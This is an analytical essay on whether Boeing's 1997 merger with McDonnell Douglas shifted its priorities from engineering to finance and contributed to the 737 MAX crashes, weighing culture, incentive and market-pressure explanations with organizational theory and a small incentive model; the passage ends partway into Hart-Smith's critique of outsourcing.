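# Boeing's engineering culture after the McDonnell Douglas merger

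## The merger, the 737 MAX crashes and the claim that connects them

Boeing is an American manufacturer of airliners, military aircraft and spacecraft. William Boeing founded it in Seattle in 1916, and in August 1997 it acquired McDonnell Douglas, its main American competitor. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Many journalists, critics and former employees connect the merger with the 737 MAX crashes. They say that engineers ran Boeing until 1997, that finance-minded managers from McDonnell Douglas then took over, and that the 737 MAX was the kind of aircraft such a company builds. This account combines several claims and does not specify how the change happened. New colleagues may have brought a new outlook, or new targets and reporting lines may have changed what people did, regardless of what they believed.

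### The merger

When the companies announced the deal in December 1996, Boeing employed 145,000 people and McDonnell Douglas 64,600. Boeing had earned $393 million in 1995, while McDonnell Douglas had lost $416 million, according to CNNfn's *Facts about the merger* (1996), which put the price at $13.3 billion. Boeing paid in its own shares. Just before the merger took effect on August 1, 1997, Boeing (1997) valued it at $16.3 billion.

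McDonnell Douglas built fighters, missiles and rockets as well as airliners, but its airliner business was struggling. The Federal Trade Commission allowed the merger even though Boeing already had about 60 percent of large-airliner sales. Its staff interviewed more than forty airlines, which agreed almost unanimously that McDonnell Douglas no longer had any real influence on the market. For decades McDonnell Douglas had invested far less than its competitors in new aircraft, factories and research. That record makes the popular account plausible, since the managers who joined Boeing came from a firm that had let its airliner business run down. The best known of them, Harry Stonecipher, had joined that firm only in 1994, though, after most of the damage was done.

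McDonnell Douglas people got a substantial minority of the top positions. Boeing (1997) named twelve directors for the merged company, four of whom had sat on the McDonnell Douglas board. Philip Condit remained Boeing's chairman and chief executive, Stonecipher became president and chief operating officer, and the two formed a joint Office of the Chairman. Boeing (1997) quoted Condit as expecting this arrangement to "help create the new culture necessary for future success." Condit did not specify what the new culture would be, so the phrase is poor evidence that anyone planned to put finance above engineering. It does show that Boeing's chief executive wanted some change of culture from the start.

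### Who held the top posts from 1997 to 2019

Four men led Boeing between the merger and the aftermath of the crashes, apart from a few months in 2005 when the chief financial officer, James Bell, filled in. The dates and careers below come from *Aerospace Leaders*, Boeing's collection of biographies.

| Name | Main posts at Boeing | Earlier career | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Condit | Chief executive, April 1996 to December 2003; chairman from February 1997 | Boeing since 1965 | Mechanical and aeronautical engineering, later management |
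| Harry Stonecipher | President and chief operating officer from August 1997; retired June 2002; chief executive, December 2003 to March 2005 | General Electric, Sundstrand, McDonnell Douglas | Began as a laboratory technician, then an engineer |
| James McNerney | Chief executive, July 2005 to July 2015; chairman to March 2016 | Procter & Gamble, McKinsey, General Electric, 3M | Bachelor of arts, MBA |
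| Dennis Muilenburg | Chief executive, July 2015 to December 2019 | Boeing since 1985 | Aerospace engineering |

Parts of the list do not fit the popular account, and the chief executives' degrees do not explain any change in priorities. Engineers did not always run the old Boeing. William Allen, a lawyer, was chief executive from 1945 to 1969 and took the company into the jet age. Frank Shrontz, who had a law degree and an MBA, was chief executive from 1986 to 1996. Together they led Boeing for about two-thirds of the half-century before Condit. Condit, who negotiated the merger for Boeing, was an engineer. So was Muilenburg, who had spent his whole career at Boeing and was chief executive when the 737 MAX entered service and when both aircraft crashed.

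It is also unclear whether the outlook Stonecipher brought to Boeing came from McDonnell Douglas. He had spent 27 years at General Electric and slightly under three at McDonnell Douglas. McNerney, who ran Boeing for the decade in which it launched and largely developed the 737 MAX, had worked at General Electric for 19 years and had never worked at McDonnell Douglas.

In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed its airliners, to Chicago. Larcker and Tayan, of Stanford's business school, report in *Boeing 737 MAX* that an executive who led the move said headquarters needed a neutral location that belonged to none of the major business units. They think the distance also reduced communication between top executives and the leaders of the airliner division.

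### The 737 MAX, the crashes and the regulator

The 737 first went into service in 1968. In December 2010 Airbus, by then Boeing's only large rival, offered a version of its A320 with new engines that burned up to 15 percent less fuel. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft instead of putting new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing changed its plan and launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, in August 2011, as *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that report after an 18-month investigation.

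The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them farther forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but MCAS used only one. Pilots were largely unaware of the system. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, false readings set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing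 all 157 people on board. The United States grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Before the FAA issues a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA has limited staff, and for more than 50 years it has delegated part of its share of this work to people in the industry. Since November 2005 it has done so through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, under which it authorizes a unit inside the manufacturer to act for it. The members of Boeing's unit are Boeing employees who approve Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf. They were called authorized representatives during the 737 MAX program, and Boeing now calls them unit members. When a manager or colleague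 interferes with their independent judgment, it is called undue pressure.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items to Boeing and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, citing the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX in 2013, and that Boeing's unit held 79 of 91 by November 2016. The count gives trivial and critical tasks equal weight, but it gives an idea of how much of the checking took place inside the company.

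### Culture, structure and incentives

The word "culture" is more useful in a narrow sense, alongside two other terms. People who discuss Boeing often use it for everything that went wrong there.

Culture means the shared habits, beliefs and expectations that guide how people in an organization act when no rule or reward decides the matter. The conduct of authorized representatives on the 737 MAX program may be an example. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which they knew of a safety concern but did not report it to the FAA, though in some of these they raised it with colleagues at Boeing. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and they did what seemed normal, which was to keep the matter in the company.

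Structure means who reports to whom, who can approve or stop a decision, and where those people work. Boeing changed its structure in 2001 when it moved its headquarters to Chicago, which put the chief executive some 1,700 miles from the airliner engineers in the Seattle area.

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines, the first customer for the 737 MAX, cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots. According to Larcker and Tayan, this financial incentive limited engineers' design choices. It also gave employees who dealt with the FAA a reason to argue against adding material to the training manuals, since more material might have led to more training.

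Real cases are seldom so easy to classify. Boeing paid the authorized representatives, so they may have kept quiet toward the FAA out of prudence as much as habit. An observer can't tell which from their behavior alone. It helps to see what happens when one of the three changes and the other two stay the same.

### The popular claim in four links

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave the popular claim official standing, but it did not test it. It noted that the merger and the move to Chicago had been "widely reported" to have shifted Boeing's emphasis from engineering to profit. It cited current and former employees who agreed, and it quoted Stonecipher's 2004 remark that he had meant to change the culture. Its own investigation concerned the design and approval of one aircraft. To test the claim, it helps to take it apart:

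1. Boeing's priorities changed after 1997.
2. The merger caused the change.
3. The change shaped the 737 MAX.
4. The flaws in the 737 MAX caused the crashes.

The claim holds only if all four links are true. If, for illustration, a reader gives each link an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. That reader would have reason to doubt the whole claim despite finding each link likely.

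The links also have different weaknesses. The first requires a comparison of Boeing before and after the merger, and memories reported after a disaster are a weak substitute. Boeing may always have cared about cost and schedule, and employees who remember an engineer's paradise may be remembering the years when the company was doing well.

The second link could be wrong even if the first is right, because Boeing was also losing market share at the time. Larcker and Tayan point out that Boeing sold roughly 70% of airliners in the early 1990s, but that its share of new orders had fallen below half by the end of the decade. A company losing market share that quickly would probably examine its costs more closely regardless of the merger.

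Boeing launched the 737 MAX fourteen years after the merger. In between, the FAA introduced the ODA, a structural change that came from outside Boeing. Airbus then forced Boeing to make a quick decision. An analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion, and Boeing might well have chosen to re-engine the 737 even with its old priorities. The third link holds only if Boeing made some particular decision, such as using a single sensor, differently from how it would have before the merger.

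The Lion Air crash involved problems with maintenance and record-keeping as well as the aircraft's design. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before. On the next flight, the same fault that occurred on the crash flight set off MCAS. That crew landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical trouble before its last flight, but MCAS pushed its nose down too. Maintenance and record-keeping in Indonesia therefore cannot explain both crashes, whereas the aircraft's design was common to both.

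### Three readings of the change

Most of the disagreement is about the second link, which has three competing readings. The culture-transfer reading is that McDonnell Douglas managers brought their outlook with them and it spread through Boeing. The incentives reading is that new targets, pay and reporting lines changed what engineers and managers did, and their beliefs followed. The market-pressure reading is that competition and investors would have pushed Boeing the same way without any merger. If these readings differ in substance, they should lead to different predictions.

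| Reading | When change should appear | Which units should change first | What should happen if Boeing reverses its incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-transfer | After August 1997, then gradually over years | Those where former McDonnell Douglas managers took charge | Old habits persist until people leave or slowly learn new ones |
| Incentives | Soon after each new target, pay plan or reporting line, whatever its date | Those that the new measures reached first | Behavior shifts within a few pay and planning cycles, and beliefs follow later |
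| Market-pressure | In step with Airbus's gains and investors' demands, possibly before 1997 | The airliner business, where Airbus competes | Improvement fades when competition tightens again |

Timing is the weakest of the three tests, because Airbus made gains both before and after the merger. A slow change in the years around 2000 would fit the culture-transfer and market-pressure explanations about equally well. Evidence from before the merger in August 1997 is more useful. If Boeing's engineers were already complaining in 1995 that schedule and cost came first, McDonnell Douglas managers can't have introduced those priorities.

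The order in which Boeing's units changed should be better evidence of whether the change came from McDonnell Douglas managers or from market pressure, because of how Boeing divided the company in August 1997. Douglas Aircraft, the McDonnell Douglas airliner business, became a division of Boeing's own Commercial Airplane Group. A unit in St. Louis under Mike Sears, previously president of McDonnell Douglas Aerospace, took over all military aircraft, including Boeing's. If an outlook spreads through daily contact with new bosses, Boeing's military aircraft staff should have changed early and the airliner engineers around Seattle late. Market pressure from Airbus would produce the opposite order. However, Stonecipher sat above both groups and could have influenced them at the same time.

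Reversing the incentives is in principle the most informative test, because it comes closest to an experiment. A board might tie bonuses to safety and give engineers a reporting line that bypasses the program managers. If behavior improves quickly, the old incentives were probably responsible for much of the earlier behavior. If people go on as before, especially in work that nobody measures, their habits no longer depend on the incentives. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, though, because promotions may still have gone to whoever delivered on time, even after the bonus plan changed on paper.

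Some combination of these readings is likelier than any one alone. Competition from Airbus may have made Boeing's directors receptive to a manager like Stonecipher. He could then have spread his outlook by changing what the company rewarded. Boeing credits him with starting a broad-based employee incentive plan at McDonnell Douglas. Engineers who worked under incentive targets for ten years might come to see them as a normal part of building aircraft and teach the next generation the same, so the culture could persist after Stonecipher left.

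## Theories of how culture, structure and incentives change engineers' behavior

Psychologists, sociologists, engineers and economists have tried to explain how a careful organization becomes less careful. They disagree about whether its members' beliefs have to change first. The culture-transfer and incentives readings of Boeing's history differ on the same question.

### Leaders and reporting lines

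Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems, and that worked well enough for members to teach it to newcomers as the correct way to think (quoted in NDU Press, 2017). In *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, Schein (1983) examined how a company's founder creates and embeds the first of these assumptions. Later leaders can also create and embed assumptions, and in a textbook chapter that O'Reilly carries online, Schein described the same set of tools for founders and their appointed successors.

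*Embedding Mechanisms*, a short summary of the theory as Schein put it in 2010, lists six main tools:

- what leaders regularly pay attention to, measure and control
- how they react to crises
- how they allocate resources
- what they model, teach and coach
- how they hand out rewards and status
- whom they recruit, promote and expel

Schein includes rewards among the ways leaders shape culture, so his theory does not belong wholly to the culture-transfer reading. An economist would say that a bonus changes what is in an engineer's interest. Schein's theory adds that engineers also take the bonus as a sign of what their leaders believe, and start to believe it themselves if the company then does well.

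In this theory, the everyday conduct of Condit, Stonecipher and McNerney matters much more than whether they had once worked at McDonnell Douglas. That conduct includes what they asked about in program reviews, how they reacted when a program ran late, and whom they promoted. Cultural change should take years, since an assumption has to seem to work before people take it for granted, and the change should outlast the leader who introduced it. Schein added in the textbook chapter that leaders judge their beliefs in the short run mainly by whether the organization is succeeding, although many beliefs have long-range consequences. The gap between short-run results and long-range consequences is wide for a maker of airliners, because savings on development appear in the next year's accounts, while a design flaw may stay hidden until airlines have flown the aircraft for some time. A leader who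 pressed for cheaper development could have appeared successful for years before such a flaw emerged.

Schein classed organizational structure as a secondary tool, which supports a culture if it is consistent with the main ones. But Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has written several books on industrial disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that campaigns to win employees' hearts and minds seldom work because the real source of a culture is the organization's structure. He argues that profit and production tend to take precedence over safety where each business unit runs its own affairs, while central control of risk favors careful operation.

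*The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (Hopkins, 2018) gives two examples of how an organization's structure shapes its culture. The first is the railways around Sydney, where a culture of punctuality led drivers to speed and contributed to a fatal crash in 1999. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, after each rush hour. Supervisors monitored individual drivers and penalized late ones, and many employees' only job was to keep the trains on time. The second example is BP after its well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP placed a safety manager on the management committee of each regional business unit. These managers reported to more senior safety managers, in a chain up to the chief executive, so they could oppose the head of the unit without endangering their careers. One of them told Hopkins, unprompted, that "structure builds culture." However, that manager worked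 for the new department, and Hopkins gives no measurements from before and after the change.

Part of the disagreement between Schein and Hopkins is about how to define culture. Hopkins defines it as a group's collective practices, "the way we do things around here." Under that definition, drivers who hurry because supervisors punish lateness have a culture of punctuality, so it is almost true by definition that structure creates culture. If culture means only habits that persist without rules or rewards, the Sydney drivers had a culture of punctuality only if they would have kept speeding after the supervisors stopped checking, and Hopkins's railway example doesn't show whether they would have.

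He argues that people dislike acting against their values, so if an organization changes what they do, their values tend to follow. He gives the example of seat belts, which few drivers wore until governments made them compulsory and began to fine people. Most drivers now think wearing one is a good idea.

Hopkins also asks why leaders choose the structures they do, and often finds the answer outside the company. In the talk *The use and abuse of culture*, Hopkins (2018) names pressure from markets and shareholders as the best-known examples of such outside causes. In his short book *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety*, Hopkins (2025) traces the crashes to a shift toward shareholder returns in the late twentieth century. His explanation is close to the market-pressure reading for the start of the causal chain and to the incentives reading for the rest.

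Hopkins singles out two arrangements inside Boeing. Executive pay gave almost no weight to aircraft safety, and engineers with safety concerns reported to fairly low-level business managers, according to *How Boeing's organisational failures contributed to 737 MAX crashes* (2024), an article from the Australian Institute of Health and Safety. Hopkins would have these engineers report to a chief engineer who has no commercial duties and answers to the chief executive and the board. On this view, the date that matters is when engineers began to answer to business managers, which may be unrelated to the August 1997 merger.

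Hopkins also expects culture to change faster than Schein does. In the 2018 talk, another speaker estimated that change takes a large organization five to seven years, and Hopkins called this nonsense. Shell once hired a Korean shipyard with a high death rate and required it to dismiss the senior manager of any area where a worker died. Hopkins said behavior changed immediately after the first dismissal. He gave no accident figures, and his account does not show whether anyone in the yard had come to think differently or only feared losing their job.

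### How care can fall while beliefs stay the same

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, published in the year of the merger, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained how behavior at work can change without a change in culture or organizational structure. He described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push people away from financial failure, and people move away from overwork to save effort. Both pressures lead toward the safety boundary. Employees constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, and under these pressures the variations that save time or money tend to prevail.

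People usually get no warning as they approach the boundary of safe operation. Designers of hazardous systems provide several layers of protection, so when someone weakens one layer, nothing visible happens. How far a person can safely go depends on what colleagues elsewhere have done to the other layers. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in separate parts of the business had dealt with the ship's stability, loads, passenger numbers, berths and timetable. Each was trying to save money locally, and none could see the combined effect. He argued that if the crew had avoided the final error, some other ordinary variation would very likely have triggered the accident later.

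If Boeing drifted in this way, its records should show many small cost cuts, each reasonable on its own, made by people in different departments who never meant to trade safety for money. Cost pressure could have caused this without a new philosophy, as long as it stayed stronger than whatever opposed it. Rasmussen mentioned a marine safety official who had said on television that banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, increasingly operated ships. Boeing's critics would make a similar complaint. The official's remark is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that people in another industry were worried at the time about financiers displacing experts, without a merger like Boeing's to blame.

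The theory is hard to refute because outsiders often learn where the safety boundary was only after an accident, and by then almost any crash can look like the end of a long drift. It also predicts drift at every manufacturer under similar pressure, so it can't by itself explain why drift happened at Boeing in particular.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyze one such pressure more exactly by considering an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. A reward therefore both encourages effort and directs it toward whatever the employer measures.

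The best bonus for a measurable task can be zero. In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner can tell whether a building contractor finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail. If the detail is essential and the contractor can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality draws all of the effort to punctuality, so the homeowner does better to pay a flat fee. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, up to a limit. For an engineer, professional pride would be one reason to do so.

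Boeing could measure delays and costs more easily than how carefully engineers anticipated failures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis implies that stronger rewards for meeting schedules would have made engineers less careful in this way, even if they valued safety as much as before. The effect would have appeared soon after the rewards changed and been largest in the units where the rewards were strongest.

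Strong rewards for output do less damage where someone else reliably checks quality. Boeing's engineers had their work checked, but on the 737 MAX many of the checkers were also Boeing employees. To the extent that these checkers faced the same rewards as the engineers, they offered less protection.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that it can reward the first job strongly without drawing effort away from the second. Hopkins arrived at a version of this separation by studying disasters, proposing a chief engineer without commercial duties. The separation has limits, because Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker paid by the piece may always be able to substitute speed for attention to detail. An engineer choosing between one sensor and two is in a similar position, since that choice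 is part of the design work that must be finished on time.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows why a change in incentives is hard to tell from a change in culture. It simplifies Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach and uses made-up numbers that do not describe Boeing.

An engineer divides effort between keeping to schedule, t₁, and taking care over safety, t₂. The reward for schedule is b₁, which includes praise and promotion as well as pay. Nobody pays for care, but the engineer's culture places a value v on it. The engineer chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

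b₁·t₁ + v·t₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂² + 2k·t₁·t₂)

The first two terms are what the engineer gains from each kind of effort. The part after the minus sign is the burden of that effort in time and fatigue. Because of the squares, each extra hour is harder than the one before. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. If k were 0, the tasks would not interfere at all, and if it were close to 1, they would draw on almost the same supply of attention.

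At the best choice, a little more effort on either task gains exactly what it costs. This gives two equations, b₁ = t₁ + k·t₂ and v = t₂ + k·t₁. Solving them gives

t₂ = (v − k·b₁) / (1 − k²)

and t₁ = (b₁ − k·v) / (1 − k²), as long as both come out positive. Care rises with v and falls with b₁. The table sets k at 0.5.

| Situation | b₁ | v | Schedule effort t₁ | Care t₂ | Care with b₁ at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
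| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stronger reward for schedule | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Culture values care less | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Raising the reward, b₁, by half or cutting the cultural value by a quarter would halve engineers' care from 0.67 to 0.33. An investigator who found only that engineers had become less careful could not tell which had happened. Returning b₁ to 1 would restore care to 0.67 if the reward had risen, but if the culture had weakened, b₁ would already be 1 and care would stay at 0.33.

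Schedule effort is another clue because it doubles in one case and rises by only a quarter in the other. But an aircraft can be late or early for many reasons besides how hard its engineers tried to be on time.

The size of these effects depends heavily on k. If k were 0.2, the same increase in the reward would reduce care by only an eighth. The case against schedule targets at Boeing is therefore stronger for teams that had no spare time than for teams that could meet a deadline and still check their work.

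### What reversed incentives can reveal

The model also shows how easily such a test can mislead. Suppose the culture has weakened, and a new chief executive, without knowing the cause, cuts the reward for schedule to 0.5, half its original level. Care returns to 0.67, so the old rewards appear to have caused the decline, although they never changed. A new safety bonus would not identify the cause either. If Boeing could measure care and paid 0.25 for each unit, care would return to 0.67 whether the reward or the culture had caused the fall.

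A better test is whether people return to their old behavior when their old incentives are restored. At Boeing, that would require knowing what the company rewarded before the change, both formally and informally, and then restoring those rewards.

The value of v may also fall while b₁ is high. Hopkins's seat-belt argument works in reverse too, since engineers who cut checks to meet a deadline may come to think the checks were excessive. If v falls from 1 to 0.9 while the reward for schedule is 1.5, care falls from 0.33 to 0.20. When the company returns the reward to 1, care recovers to 0.53, which is still below its level before the reward rose. If v had fallen to 0.75, care would have dropped to zero under the high reward and recovered only to 0.33, the same level as in the table's last row, where the incentives never changed.

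Restoring the old incentives can therefore support the incentives explanation more strongly than it can refute it. If engineers' care recovers only partly, either the culture changed on its own or the incentives changed it and it has yet to change back. The longer the high rewards lasted, the harder it is to tell which happened. A quick partial improvement followed by a slow one would suggest that both incentives and culture were involved.

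Companies also tend to reverse course when it is hardest to tell whether the change worked. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, a paper in *Safety Science*, discusses why they resist central control of risk and restructure only after a major accident. Boeing decided to have its engineers report through the chief engineer only after the two crashes (Fortune, 2019). By then, fear of another accident might have made engineers more careful even if the reporting lines had stayed the same. In the model, the crashes would raise v just as the company lowered b₁. Rasmussen thought a safety campaign works only while it keeps up pressure against the demands of the work, so his theory suggests checking whether any improvement lasts. An improvement that came mostly from the shock should fade as people forget the crashes, while one that came from lower rewards for meeting the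 schedule should last as long as those rewards stay low.

All of this assumes that someone can observe care, which the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis cannot measure. Hopkins (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*. When Boeing's chief executive began a campaign for new company values in early 2025, Hopkins argued that Boeing should instead reward employees for reporting problems. Every three months, a panel at each site would choose the report that had done most to reveal a serious danger, and its author would receive at least a thousand dollars. Hopkins opposes any target for the number of reports, since too many would overwhelm the system. Judging reports by quality avoids the crudest form of the measurement problem, but the panel still can't reward an engineer who thought of a failure early and designed it out, because that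 engineer had nothing to report.

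## What people inside Boeing said at the time and later

Boeing's engineers and managers were already arguing about the company's priorities in 2000, eighteen years before the first 737 MAX crash, so knowledge of the crashes could not have influenced what they said then. But many of the best-known accounts of Boeing's decline rely on people who spoke after 2018 and knew about the crashes.

### What engineers and managers told Fortune in 2000

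The fullest early account is *Boeing VS. Boeing* (Useem, 2000), which the business magazine Fortune published on October 2, 2000. It reported that Condit was getting angry e-mails from engineers who felt he had betrayed the Boeing legacy. For the first time since the start of the jet age, Boeing had no plans for an all-new airliner. It had cut research spending and shrunk its workforce from 230,000 to 185,000, and in 1999 Airbus had sold more aircraft than Boeing.

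The engineers blamed the merger. More than one analyst called it a "reverse takeover," and a joke went around Seattle that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. Some new practices came from McDonnell Douglas's headquarters in St. Louis, such as a rule that employees bill expenses in their own names. Stonecipher also pushed managers to be tougher with the workforce. Boeing adopted the slogan "Less family, more team" and stopped automatically extending one union's gains to the others. Don Krebs, a psychologist who advised Boeing, told Useem he thought the St. Louis culture was dominant.

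Debby Hopkins, whom Stonecipher recruited from General Motors Europe as chief financial officer, taught Boeing's managers to think about finance. At a retreat in the California desert in 1999, she gave them lessons in "managing for value." She explained return on assets and economic profit, which is the profit left after a charge for the capital a business uses. Her charts showed which "levers" raised the company's valuation. The managers began to ask many questions once they saw the share price as another engineering problem.

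Debby Hopkins left after 16 months, but Boeing kept her methods. Every Thursday from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Alan Mulally, who ran the airliner business, and his managers went through a color-coded spreadsheet of measures including material costs, inventory, overtime and defects. Schein would have expected such a routine to shape the culture. Seddik Belyamani, Boeing's head of airliner sales, said the big cultural change was that Boeing no longer sold airplanes just for the fun of it.

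Boeing also sent managers to a leadership center outside St. Louis. McDonnell Douglas had planned the center before the merger, and Stonecipher had modeled it on General Electric's center at Crotonville. In one two-week program, managers ran a simulated business, and Condit often came to play a Wall Street analyst who harshly criticized their earnings reports.

Jim Collins, a business author, gave Useem the best-known warning. His book *Built to Last* had used Boeing as an example of lasting greatness and McDonnell Douglas as the weaker comparison. Collins thought Boeing had succeeded by asking what it could build instead of what it made sense to build. If the McDonnell Douglas outlook was spreading through Boeing, he said, the company was "doomed to mediocrity."

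### The managers' defense

Stonecipher and Condit responded that the old Boeing did not know what its aircraft cost. Stonecipher once asked at the Renton plant, where Boeing assembled the 737, how much money was tied up in a particular fuselage, and nobody could tell him. He complained that a question about aerodynamics would bring 20 people to his door within an hour, while a question about cost took 30 days to answer, and the answer might be wrong. The previous chief financial officer had not trusted even line managers with cost figures.

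The factories were also disorganized. Boeing tracked the four million parts of an airliner with a manual numbering system dating from its Second World War bombers, so changing one part of the 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages of drawings. About 30 percent of drawings gave a wrong part number, and workers sometimes rode bicycles around the plant to find a spare. Boeing also had 450 separate computer systems, few of which could exchange data.

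Condit, an engineer who had spent his career at Boeing, rejected the idea that McDonnell Douglas had captured him. Some colleagues had found him too abstract and too reluctant to face conflict, and he saw Stonecipher, a tougher financial manager, as a counterweight to his own style. He told Useem that he did not believe he could have managed without someone like Stonecipher.

By the autumn of 2000, the managers could point to a drop in the labor needed to build a new 737, from as much as 30,000 hours to 6,500. In the Everett plant, a laser-guided process let a handful of workers fit 747 fuselage panels without adjustment, where a dozen had once trimmed and shimmed them. The new process was both cheaper and better engineering, so attention to cost did not always reduce quality. These examples don't show what managers would do when cost and quality conflicted.

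Boeing had also begun this work before the merger. Ron Woodard, then head of the airliner business, started replacing the numbering system in 1994, apparently counting on it to cut costs by a quarter. The project was badly behind when a surge of orders arrived, and Stonecipher based much of his case for change on the resulting production shutdown of October 1997. This part of the history fits the market-pressure reading better than the culture-transfer reading, because Boeing's own managers were trying to cut costs while McDonnell Douglas was still a competitor.

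### The engineers' strike

The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA) was an unlikely union to shut down Boeing. Fewer than half of the people it represented were paying dues when contract talks began, and its only earlier strike had lasted a day. At nine in the morning on February 9, 2000, thousands of engineers and technicians around Seattle walked out, some in the middle of a meeting with the FAA. More than 17,000 people joined the strike, which lasted 40 days, according to KNKX's public radio report *Boeing engineers' strike in 2000 casts shadow over current talks* (2013).

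The strikers talked about respect as much as money. *Prideless In Seattle* (Braham, 2000), written during the strike, quoted the union's executive director, Charles Bofferding, complaining of "an obsession with short-term costs" since the merger. Just before the walkout, Jim Dagnon, Boeing's head of personnel, had angered engineers by telling The Seattle Times that Boeing was changing from a company where engineers were "the center of the universe" to one where cost and efficiency mattered as much as good design. Dagnon was also an outsider, but he had come to Boeing in 1997 from the railroads, not from McDonnell Douglas.

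Boeing denied that its commitment to engineering had declined. Its spokesman told Braham that fewer people than usual were leaving, and that research spending was low because the company had finished the 777 and was between major programs. The explanation for the low spending is reasonable, since development spending rises and falls with each new aircraft.

Part of the engineers' anger came from an ordinary contract dispute. Boeing had just given its machinists a 10 percent bonus and a medical plan they did not have to pay for, and Condit had praised that contract as the best in the industry. Boeing's first offer to the engineers had no bonus and a less generous medical plan. Geoff Stamper, Boeing's chief negotiator, told KNKX that the machinists' contract was not much better, but that he could not point out its drawbacks without upsetting the machinists. One engineer estimated that the two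 sides were about $40 million apart over three years, less than Boeing would spend on electricity.

Boeing and SPEEA also disagreed about how to set raises. Boeing wanted supervisors to set each engineer's raise, while SPEEA wanted more of the money guaranteed to everyone. Boeing said it wanted to reward its best performers. Its proposal would also have given managers more power over engineers who might one day have to tell them that a design was not ready, though Braham does not report that anyone objected for this reason.

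The engineers had unusual leverage because some of them approved designs and parts for the FAA. Boeing might need signatures from more than 50 of these engineers before it could deliver an aircraft. By the union's count, all but 24 of the 416 with this role in the Seattle area joined the strike. Boeing's share price fell from $44.63 to $35.63, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message*.

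Bofferding and Stan Sorscher, a Boeing physicist who led the union's negotiators, then went uninvited to a conference for Boeing investors in California. One money manager wrote down the cost of the union's demands and said he lost that much in rounding errors every day. Boeing soon agreed to all of the union's demands. Sorscher believes investors forced the settlement. If so, the engineers won with help from the shareholders they blamed for Boeing's new priorities.

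Two years later, 88 percent of the union's members around Seattle approved the next contract, Corliss reported in *SPEEA heeds strike lesson*. The anger of 2000 may therefore have had a lot to do with one bad offer. But airlines were buying few aircraft in 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, so engineers who still disliked the company's direction were in a poor position to strike again.

### Hart-Smith's warning about outsourcing

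A year after the strike, an engineer who had come from McDonnell Douglas warned Boeing against copying that company. L. J. Hart-Smith, an authority on joining aircraft structures, had joined its Douglas airliner business in 1968. *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001), an internal paper for a Boeing technical symposium in St. Louis, argued that a manufacturer that outsources its work also gives its suppliers the profit. His main example was the DC-10, which Douglas outsourced heavily. By his account, the subcontractors made all of the profits on it, while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns and could no longer pay for new aircraft.

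Hart-Smith explained why managers would not see this happening. A company that outsources a part has to write a more exact specification, transport the part, send its own staff to help the supplier, and fix whatever does not fit. Accountants book these costs as overhead on the work that stays in-house. That work then looks more expensive, which strengthens the case for outsourcing it too. Hart-Smith joked that the sales department would eventually be the only one left to carry the overhead, and that the company would then outsource it.

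Much of the paper is an attack on a single measure, return on net assets, or RONA:

RONA = profit ÷ net assets

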